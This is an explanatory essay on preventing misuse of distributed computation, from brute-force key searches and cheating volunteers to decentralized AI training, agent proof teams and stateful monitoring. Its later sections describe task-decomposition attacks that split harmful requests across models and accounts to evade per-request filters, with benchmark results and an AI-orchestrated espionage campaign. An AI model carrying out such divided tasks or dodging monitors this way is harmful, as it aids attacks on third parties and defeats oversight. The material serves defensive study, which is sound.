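# Preventing misuse of distributed computation while still enabling hard computations

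## Background: who takes part in a distributed computation, and what counts as misuse

Distributed computation divides one job among many computers, or many running copies of a program, each of which does a part. *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, by Szajda, Lawson and Owen, lists some ordinary uses, including comparing DNA sequences, folding proteins, rendering graphics for entertainment, running statistical models for finance and finding large prime numbers, but it also lists searching for encryption keys. Someone who can borrow enough machines can finish jobs that no single machine could finish in a reasonable time, and some of those jobs involve breaking the encryption that protects other people's data. AI services now also divide large tasks among many instances of one model.

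Four parties matter. The requester wants the job done and combines the results. The workers are the computers, their owners or the AI instances that carry out parts of the job. The overseer is whoever is responsible for stopping harmful jobs, such as a service provider or a regulator. The outside public takes no part in the computation but may suffer from its result. Misuse means using the shared computation to seriously harm these people.

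Much of the older literature has no overseer. It calls the requester the "supervisor", and in the model of Szajda and colleagues the supervisor is a trusted server that assigns tasks to untrusted people. The model does not address whether the job itself should run.

### One search, two purposes

Suppose that some data is encrypted with one of 2^40 possible keys, about 1.1 trillion. All are equally likely, so the only way to find the right one is to try them. A machine that tests a million keys a second needs almost 13 days to try them all. If a requester splits the keys evenly among 1,000 such machines, the full search takes a little over 18 minutes, and finding the key takes half that on average.

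A requester may be trying to recover a forgotten password to an old archive of family papers, or to break into a stranger's account using a copy of the stranger's protected login data. In both cases, a worker receives a range of keys, a scrambled target and a test for success, and does the same arithmetic. The jobs differ in who owns the target, which the worker can't learn from the computation. Encryption can hide even the target from workers, as can secret sharing, which splits a value into shares that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined.

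Existing software can also be used legitimately or misused. Fitcrack, a distributed password-cracking system, recovers passwords for documents, archives and disk volumes. It also cracks raw cryptographic hashes, the scrambled values that many services store in place of passwords, and a hash does not identify whose password it represents.

The example is close to a real event. In January 1997 the company RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to whoever first broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, one of 2^40 possible keys. Goldberg (1997) announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had broken it in just under three and a half hours, using about 250 idle workstations at the University of California, Berkeley, that together tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, he had tested a little under a third of the possible keys when he found the right one and could read the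 message, "This is why you should use a longer key." One of those workstations alone would have needed nearly four months to test every key.

Goldberg wanted to discredit the US rule that then limited exportable products to 40-bit keys, and to get it lifted. But people abroad were relying on products of that strength, and much the same search would have opened their messages too.

### Finding an answer and checking it

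A hard computation is one whose answer takes a lot of work to find, even if it is easy to check. Searching for an encryption key is an extreme example. The volunteer network distributed.net spent 1,757 days looking for a 64-bit key in a contest, with 331,252 people taking part. *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002), the network's announcement, reports that an ordinary PC in Tokyo returned the right key on 14 July 2002. Finding it took almost 16 billion billion trials, about 85% of all the possibilities, though a single trial was enough to check it.

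Checking requires some way to recognise success. If the requester already knows a piece of the original text, the test is a simple comparison. If not, as Szajda and colleagues point out, the worker has to decide whether a decrypted text looks plausible, which is a vaguer test.

A report that the key has been found is also much easier to check than a report that it hasn't. Confirming a key takes one trial, but confirming that a worker's range doesn't contain the key takes another 1.1 billion, because the only proof is to do the work again. In the running example, 999 of the 1,000 workers should find nothing, so a worker who reports "nothing found" without starting the program will be right 999 times out of 1,000. If ten workers do this, the search has a 1% chance of missing the key, and the requester won't know which range to repeat. Sometimes workers send no report at all. Clayton's *Brute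 force attacks on cryptographic keys* describes a 40-bit search in August 1995 in which 22% of the key space went out to volunteers and no results came back.

### Four problems that are easy to confuse

Workers sometimes cheat the requester. An early case was SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Biersdorfer (2001), in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, reported that participants seemed to have tampered with fewer than 1% of the work units, yet the project's coordinator, David Anderson, estimated that in some months half of its resources had gone to detecting cheaters. The cheaters apparently wanted only a high place in a public ranking. Money gives a stronger motive, and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, starts from the observation that paid participants have an incentive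 to claim credit for work they did not do.

*Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (Goodrich, 2009) reports that SETI@home guarded against false answers by sending every task to two participants, and to a third if the first two disagreed. In the key search, this would leave 1,000 machines doing the work of 500, and two workers who agreed on the same false answer would still go undetected. Researchers have since looked for checks that require less computation and for payment rules that make honest work more profitable than cheating.

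Researchers do not entirely agree on what counts as cheating. Goodrich counts only wrong answers, so a worker who does nothing and reports "nothing found" has not cheated if the report happens to be true. Szajda and colleagues count claiming credit for work not performed, returning incorrect results, and withholding significant ones. Under both definitions, the victim is the requester. If the job is to find a key for a break-in, a worker who finds the key and withholds it has cheated the requester but protected the target. Better defences against cheating therefore do not prevent misuse, and they would make a harmful job more reliable.

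A requester can use computers whose owners don't know they are taking part. SETI@home's volunteers at least knew, because they had to install its software. *Parasitic computing* (2001), a paper in *Nature* by Albert-László Barabási and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, showed that a requester can do without even that consent. Computers on the internet routinely use a little arithmetic to check incoming messages for corruption. The researchers made this arithmetic test candidate answers to a puzzle, so that a reply came back only when a candidate was right. Web servers in North America, Asia and Europe together solved an NP-complete problem this way, without their owners' knowledge. Answers to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. The puzzle harmed no one, and the researchers stressed that they had only a proof of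 concept, according to Scientific American's *'Parasitic Computing' Can Use Your PC When You're Not Looking*.

Criminals break into other people's machines directly. In cryptojacking, they use those machines without permission to earn cryptocurrency, which some networks pay out in return for computation. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign that has been running since April 2026. Most of the hijacked servers appear to run open-source AI services. The intruders also use them to search for new victims, so the hijacking harms third parties as well as costing the owners money.

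A worker can consent to a job and still be wrong about who benefits. *BGP attack hijacks Bitcoin mining* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 a thief has been diverting the finished work of Bitcoin miners around the world and collecting the rewards. The miners' equipment still does its intended calculations, which reveal little about where the results are going. This case is at the edge of misuse as defined above because the harm falls on the workers themselves.

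Workers, or the companies that run them, may watch for abuse and still miss a harmful job that has been split up, because each of them handles only a fragment. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators divided their attacks into small tasks that looked innocent and had the company's Claude model carry them out without the full context. They targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work.

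All those pieces passed through one company, which noticed suspicious activity and spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them. That kind of reconstruction is harder when the pieces are spread across several companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts that distribute their traffic over Anthropic's own service and other firms' cloud platforms. Those networks aimed to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models, and the harm was mainly a breach of the company's terms and regional limits, but the same technique could be used for other purposes.

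A requester can also change providers. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. This evidence comes from the operators' own reports and calls for some caution, but it fits OpenAI's wider finding that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

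**Clusters can escape rules written for single machines.** The purpose of a cluster may be plain, unlike that of a divided job, but no rule applies to its total computing power. In August 2000 the United States set a new threshold for computer exports to countries such as Russia and China, requiring a licence for any machine that could perform more than 28,000 million theoretical operations per second. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the auditors who serve Congress, points out that people had already linked readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 million, two and a half times the threshold. No single machine in such a cluster needed a licence. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that these clusters were harder to operate than to build, since without a vendor's software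 people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling themselves. This extra work slows a determined government but does not stop it.

### Two aims

GAO describes US export policy on computers as weighing the economic interest in selling them against the security interest in denying them to adversaries. Distributed computation requires a similar balance. Legitimate hard jobs should still finish, and harmful ones should become impossible or, failing that, detectable, unprofitable or improbable.

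In the key search, a longer key comes closest to making the break-in impossible, but it hinders the owner who forgot a password just as much. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would occupy the same 1,000 machines for about 585 years in either case. The weaker protections can hinder the thief more than the owner. An overseer who asks for proof of ownership might detect the thief. If the machine time costs more than the account is worth, the thief loses money, while the owner of the family papers may be glad to pay. The overseer could also limit a requester to 1% of the key space, which gives a 1% chance of success, and lift that limit for someone who proves ownership.

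Banning all sharing would end useful hard computations, such as the protein folding, along with the break-ins. A literal ban is also impossible. Parasitic computing worked because a computer that answers messages from strangers is already doing small calculations for them, and the internet depends on such answers. A ban also wouldn't reliably prevent misuse, because a requester with enough money doesn't need other people's computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a single key-search machine that, by Clayton's figures, tested nearly 89 billion keys a second. It could have tested all 2^40 keys in about twelve seconds.

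Allowing every job lets the harmful ones finish along with the good ones, and the harmful ones take less time every year. At the speed they worked, the volunteers of August 1995, about 200 people, would have taken 2.8 days to cover 2^40 keys. By 2002, distributed.net's peak speed, on a different cipher, would have covered that many in four seconds. There is still a serious argument for keeping powerful tools widely available. Anthropic contends that the abilities its attackers exploited are also crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage case. Anthropic sells Claude and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but even it does not let every job run. It banned the accounts and expanded its detection.

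## Which hard problems can be divided among independent computers

A job divides well among independent computers when its parts need little communication, its results take little computation to check, and there is a simple way to combine them. Searching for an encryption key is one of the easiest jobs to divide, because the workers never have to contact one another and the requester just keeps the key that works. Even this search only partly meets the checking condition, since a report of "nothing found" takes a lot of computation to confirm.

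Weather forecasting is harder to divide. A forecaster can give each computer its own patch of the atmosphere, but air moves between patches, so each computer repeatedly needs the latest values from its neighbours. That exchange is quick over the fast links inside a supercomputer, but computers on home internet connections would spend most of their time waiting for data.

### Amdahl's law

Most jobs also include some work that has to happen in order. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that this work limits the gain from extra machines, however many there are. If a fraction s of the job is sequential and n machines share the rest evenly, the job runs faster than on one machine by a factor of

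1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

A job might need 100 hours on one machine, 5 of them for steps that must run in sequence. Ten machines finish it in 14.5 hours, a hundred in just under 6, and a thousand in about 5.1. Going from a hundred machines to a thousand saves only 51 minutes. The job takes at least 5 hours on any number of machines, so it can never run more than 20 times faster than on one.

The search through 2^40 keys has a tiny sequential part. Suppose the requester spends one minute in total preparing the ranges and collecting the reports. A million machines would cut the search itself from almost 13 days to about a second, but the requester would still need that minute, so adding machines can make the whole job at most about 18,000 times faster.

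The formula overestimates the speedup in one way, because it leaves out the time machines spend communicating, which usually grows with their number. But it can also be too pessimistic. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people with more machines usually take on bigger jobs, and that the sequential part often hardly grows. A search for a 64-bit key might take the same minute to prepare, but it would take those million machines up to 213 days to run.

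### Puzzles that extra machines cannot speed up

A time-lock puzzle is designed to be almost entirely sequential. It is quick to make, but solving it takes a set number of steps, one after another. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described the best-known version in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until some time has passed.

The maker chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n, a starting number a, and a number of steps t. To solve the puzzle, someone squares a, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same with that remainder, t times in all. The last remainder unlocks the message.

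With p = 11 and q = 23, for example, n is 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71. (The third number is 3 because 16 × 16 is 256, which leaves 3 after division by 253.)

The maker can skip this chain. Ten successive squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024, and Euler's theorem lets anyone who knows p and q shrink that exponent. The maker divides 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1), here 220, and keeps the remainder, 144. Dividing 2^144 by 253 also leaves a remainder of 71.

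The shortcut saves little time in this small example, but a great deal in a real puzzle. If t is 86.4 billion, a solver doing a million squarings a second needs a day. If n has 2,048 binary digits, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications, which take a few milliseconds at the same speed.

A second machine cannot start on the second half of the chain until the first half is finished, because it needs the number that the first half produces. A thief with a thousand hijacked servers would therefore solve the puzzle barely sooner than with one. However, anyone who finds p and q, the factors of n, can use the maker's shortcut, and many machines can share that search. So n has to be large enough that factoring it would take longer than doing the squarings. No other shortcut is publicly known, but nobody has proved that none exists.

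Faster machines shorten the delay, so it is hard to predict in years. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that required almost 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor, and a separate team with specialised hardware needed about two months.

### Simulating proteins on volunteers' computers

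Protein simulations can be divided among independent computers, even though they look almost as sequential as a time-lock puzzle. The program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats from the new positions. Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, runs a great many short simulations from different starting shapes instead of one long one, so the computers never have to contact one another. Its researchers combine the results into a statistical model of how the protein moves from one shape to another.

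The project peaked in 2020, when many people offered their computers for coronavirus research. It reached 2.43 × 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. The project lost much of that capacity as the emergency passed.

### Training an AI model over the internet

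Training a language model adjusts its parameters, a very long list of numbers, in many small steps. At each step, the computers process some text and calculate how to change every parameter so that the model predicts that text better. The usual way to divide this work is to give each computer a copy of the model and different text, then average the changes they calculate before the next step.

That averaging takes far too long over the internet. Epoch AI considers a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek v3, trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each round of averaging would take about eight days, and training would need about 235,000 rounds, so it would take about 5,000 years.

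In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which makes the exchanges much rarer. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for many steps, on its own share of the text.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends out the difference.
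4. The workers average these differences and use the average to update the shared model, which begins the next round.

Douillard and colleagues found that workers could take up to 500 training steps between communications with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. The loss grows with the number of workers, because their copies of the model drift apart between communications. According to Epoch AI, using eight workers instead of one reduces quality as much as cutting the computing power by a third. If that trend continued, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

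Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that divided the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. Workers kept a running total of what they had left out and added most of it to the next round, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually be sent. They also exchanged differences only once every 30 steps. Together, the two measures cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending everything at every step.

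The resulting model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. In each round, the workers computed for 20 minutes and spent about 70 seconds communicating. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres, could join without approval. A validator chose which contributions to use, mainly by testing whether they improved the model's predictions on small samples of text. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of about 17 in each round.

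Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta had trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions (67.1% against 65.6%), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). These results are good evidence that training over the internet need not ruin a model. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison does not show that Covenant-72B is close to today's best models.

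A large model does not fit into the memory of one consumer graphics card, so the company Pluralis splits the model itself across many devices. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, each device holds one stage of the model and passes its results to the next, and several devices hold copies of the same stage in case one drops out. Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world to train a model of 7.5 billion parameters. In September 2026 it then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, in a run it describes as a systems test. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 1% as much computation as training Covenant-72B.

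Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to divide. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful kinds of answer more likely. Workers can generate the attempts separately because no attempt depends on another. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with help from volunteers, some of whom could take part with consumer graphics cards. The volunteers' machines downloaded the current model, attempted problems in mathematics and programming, and sent their answers to central machines, which made all the updates. Workers could keep using a slightly outdated copy of the model while a new one downloaded, so slow connections did not delay them. A check called TOPLOC tested whether workers had run the right model.

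Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in the INTELLECT-2 run and estimates that the attempts took four times as much computing as the updates. The run improved an existing model, QwQ-32B, so it does not show that volunteers could train such a model from scratch in the same way.

Epoch AI thinks that how far training over the internet can scale depends more on hardware than on technique. In December 2025, it estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, does not change that ratio much. But the computation used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends held, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

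Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last that long, and uses other large networks to estimate its limit. At its peak rate, Folding@home would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is similar to what training a model of GPT-4's generation took. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. It can't train AI models, but the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a leading model in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but are unlikely to catch up this decade.

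That range is very wide, largely because people have different reasons for taking part. Folding@home's volunteers worked without pay, while Bitcoin's miners expect to be paid. Which problems can be divided also matters for laws that apply only to large training runs, since people might divide a run to avoid them.

Large companies can also use these methods on hardware they already own, without needing to attract volunteers. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a version called Decoupled DiLoCo, which can use idle chips in different places and combine different generations of chips in one run.

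### Proofs that a computer can check

Teams of AI agents (instances of a model that use software tools to work through tasks) can also divide intellectual work. Some of their largest projects are in mathematics. Published proofs leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that divides such a job. One example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. It implies that if you pick more than half the corners of a cube in n dimensions, at least one of them has √n or more neighbours among the corners you picked. The proof rests on a few smaller statements, or lemmas. An agent first writes a short proof that the conjecture holds if the lemmas do, and Lean can check this before anyone has proved the lemmas.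 Each lemma then becomes a separate job. Once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the conjecture as proved.

Proving a theorem in Lean suits division unusually well, because an agent working on one lemma needs at most the statements of the others, not their proofs. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so the requester doesn't have to trust the agent. If an agent fails, its lemma stays unproved, whereas in a key search, a computer that falsely reports "nothing found" can make the search miss the key without anyone noticing.

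Agents can also split a theorem badly. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent proposed a false lemma. A second agent disproved it, and the first added a missing condition. The corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

Agents still need to keep track of the whole project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of its Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which keeps a map of all the statements and how they depend on one another. The proof took 11 days, with occasional direction from one researcher. It is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

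Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second run with 1,000 agents, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher steering. Anthropic made one agent the leader and the rest helpers, and gave them a shared database for claiming tasks, leaving notes and recording finished work. The agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as in the first run, and wrote one-seventh as much. But they used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved, so we can't tell from the two runs how much of the gain came from having more agents.

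Chen and colleagues offer another reason not to judge such projects by the number of agents. Six agents on two ordinary subscriptions produced 151,000 lines from a textbook in 13 days. An earlier project by a single organisation used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook in a week, at an estimated cost of $100,000. The six agents ran on stronger models, so the comparison is rough.

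Amdahl's law applies here too, because in many large projects every finished piece has to pass through a single queue before it joins the shared proof, and a change to one file can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. According to Chen and colleagues, this queue becomes the main bottleneck for large teams. Prove2Me avoids much of the rechecking by storing each statement separately from its proof and never changing either once an agent has submitted it.

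Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. An agent might leave out a condition and then correctly prove the wrong statement. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their originals. Their remedy is to have people check the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestones. The many lemmas in between don't need this check, because they matter only if they help prove something that people have checked.

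Mathematicians divided up large proofs long before they had software to check the parts. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, which took 24 days and about 43.1 million lines. The agents began with a blueprint of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put online in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

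The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team had to take a different route.

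## Why harmless parts can make a harmful whole

Safety is compositional if a whole is safe whenever all of its parts are safe. For example, a building is free of asbestos if every room is, so an inspector can check the rooms one at a time. If the safety of distributed computation were compositional, a provider could check each request on its own and discard it after answering, and providers would never need to share information with each other.

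A distributed computation can be harmful even if each of its parts is harmless. People divide a job because the results combine into something no single worker could produce, and they can produce a harmful result in the same way.

### The smallest counterexample

Suppose a forbidden result requires both A and B, and one agent has A while another has B. Neither can produce the result alone, so an overseer who checks them separately correctly concludes that each is safe. But if they share what they have, they can produce the result.

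Checking the parts more carefully would not help, as secret sharing shows. Suppose someone wants to split a secret number, either 0 or 1, between two people. They toss a coin and give the first person 0 for heads or 1 for tails. They give the second person the same number if the secret is 0, and the other number if it is 1. Each person's number alone is equivalent to a coin toss and contains no information about the secret, but the two people can learn it for certain by comparing numbers.

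Harm can also build up by simple addition. If an overseer limits each requester in the key search to 1% of the keys, a thief with a hundred accounts can still test them all.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns the example of A and B into a theorem about AI agents. The model has a set of capabilities, some of them forbidden, and a set of rules. Each rule gives new capabilities to an agent that already has certain others. An agent can reach the capabilities it starts with and any it gains by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set of capabilities is safe if an agent starting with it can't reach a forbidden one. The theorem is that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe set. The proof is the example itself, with three capabilities (A, B and the forbidden result) and one rule.

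The theorem holds only if at least one rule requires two capabilities together. If every rule required only one, one of two agents could always reach alone whatever they could reach together, so combining safe agents would always be safe. The model also assumes that agents pool all their capabilities and never use them up.

This adds very little mathematically to the example, and Spera concedes that the idea is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how people combine limited permissions into greater ones. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often the failure happens. Spera examined 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Such rules are therefore common in ordinary work, though we can't tell from these runs how often they lead to harm.

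The procedure behind the theorem is more useful, because an overseer can apply it to a whole group. The overseer pools what all the agents have, applies the rules, and checks whether anything forbidden appears. A computer can do this quickly even for a large system. But the overseer needs a complete list of the rules, including any that nobody has discovered yet, and has to know which agents are working together.

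### Information that leaks across many answers

Spera's rules are all-or-nothing, but the answer to a question often helps only a little. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities to measure that help. It considers someone who wants the answer to a forbidden question and asks an AI model other, permitted questions. The person may work out the forbidden answer even if the model never states it.

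Let p be the probability that the person gives to the correct forbidden answer beforehand, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leak is

p′ × log₂(p′/p)

measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Someone who goes from 10% to 90% has gained about 2.9 bits. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% has also become nine times as confident, but the leak is only 0.03 bits, because that person still has almost no idea of the answer.

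Now suppose that a filter guarantees an average leak of at most ε bits from any single answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers together leak at most

kε + the dependence between the answers

The second term measures how much the answers reveal about one another beyond what the forbidden answer explains. In the coin example, each share alone leaks nothing, so ε is zero, but the two shares together leak one bit. That bit comes entirely from the second term, and a filter that checks one answer at a time does not limit that term.

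If the second term is zero, the leaks add up. To guarantee a total of at most 1 bit over 100 answers, the provider then has to limit each answer to 0.01 bits. This is very strict, since an answer that raises someone's confidence from 25% to 26% leaks about 0.015 bits.

A filter this strict also limits harmless users. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much such a user can learn from one reply. The bound is the sum of ε, how much of the user's question would remain open to someone who knew the forbidden answer, and how far the reply moves an attacker towards harmless beliefs. Knowing the forbidden answer would not help settle a question about medieval trade, so the bound is too high to matter there. But it might settle most of a doctor's question about how a toxin acts on the body. The bound could then be close to ε, and the doctor would learn almost nothing. The trade-off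 therefore mainly affects dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge can help or harm.

These proofs rest on premises that are hard to satisfy in practice:

- **The provider knows what attackers might already believe.** Someone who already has A needs only B. Glukhov and colleagues guard against the worst attacker in a given range, but a wider range means withholding more from everyone.
- **The provider can list the forbidden questions and their answers.** This may be feasible for known weapons. It is much harder for software flaws that nobody has found yet.
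- **The provider can limit the number of questions.** Otherwise the bound grows without end. A limit per account works only if opening new accounts costs something.

Distributed computation poses a further problem because the proofs treat harm as something a person learns. In the key search, the thief may already have a scrambled target and a test for success, which together determine the key. An ideal reasoner could deduce the key from these, so on a strict reading, a worker who reports it tells the thief nothing new. The thief lacks the computation needed to find the key, and limiting information does not limit how much computation other people's machines supply.

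I would read the theorems as

 a strong argument against relying on checks of single answers, and not as a design for a better filter.

### Experiments with divided tasks

Glukhov and colleagues also tested the idea on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters flagged as unsafe. Small models asked larger, guarded models other questions, then tried to answer the originals. They gained more information this way than with an established jailbreaking method, which gets a model to break its own rules. Experts had not considered the original questions explicitly dangerous, so the test used them as a stand-in for explicitly dangerous knowledge.

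The parts can also come from different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied but lacked skill. One test had 300 tasks, each requiring a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The capable model produced nothing harmful, so even a perfect filter on its output would have blocked nothing.

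The gain varied a lot between pairs. Mistral 7B scored 24% alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Llama 2 13B rose only from zero to 4%. GPT-4 graded the programs and Claude 3 Opus had helped to generate the tasks, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Still, grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. Jones and colleagues also found that success tended to rise with the ability of either model. Developers therefore can't fully determine how a model could be misused before they release it, because someone else may later release a better model to combine with it.

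In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which help from a guarded model would make a real difference. Their method, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, keeps a question only if weak models get it wrong, safety-trained models refuse it, and all the strong models willing to answer it agree. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions.

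GPT-5 refused nearly all the biology questions and got only 1.3% right under direct questioning. A weak model that divided the questions and used GPT-5's help got 51% right, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak. The weak model's score on its own, which was close to guessing, is a fairer baseline than the 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, got 65% right under direct questioning, and jailbreaks raised its score slightly more than dividing the questions did. Dividing a task seems to help most against the models that refuse most reliably. However, fifty questions is a small sample, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

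The divided questions were also hard to detect one at a time. Brown and colleagues measured how often Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, rated a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect filter would score 1. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the divided questions. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its score on the divided questions to 0.76. Llama Guard is also far smaller than the models it protects, and filters that use little compute have provable limits.

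### The 2025 espionage case

The best-documented real example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which only the operators knew the whole plan. The campaign's sustained activity led to its detection, but only after it was already under way. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which Anthropic notes is far beyond the pace of human hackers. Investigators then worked out the campaign's extent by connecting activity across accounts and sessions, which they could not have done by checking any single task.

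The case does not show how much dividing the work mattered, because the operators also deceived the model in other ways. It also comes from one company's account of its own service. Claude sometimes mistakenly claimed to have found working login details, which hindered the operators because they had to check its results, much as an honest requester has to check the work of unreliable volunteers.

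Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of operating has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### Judging requests together

The main defense against divided misuse is stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with earlier ones, including those from other accounts. This can work because weak evidence accumulates across requests. Suppose one user in 10,000 is carrying out an attack, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. A single such request raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is too low to justify refusing it. Ten such requests from one user, if each counts as independent evidence, multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, which raises the probability to about 86%.

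The simplest version keeps a history for each user. In the benchmark study, Brown and colleagues had a monitor store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the detection score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both judges became less precise when harmless requests made up most of an attacker's history. Brown and colleagues also assumed that the provider could trace every request to the right user.

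Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption and looked for related requests across accounts. Their monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar lists. It then adds the conversation to the nearest cluster of earlier ones, or starts a new cluster if none is close.
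3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has gathered enough evidence, a language model examines the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Clusters save a lot of work. If 100,000 earlier conversations form 1,000 clusters, the system compares a new request with 1,000 clusters instead of 100,000 conversations. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay, and the rest wait while the language model examines the cluster.

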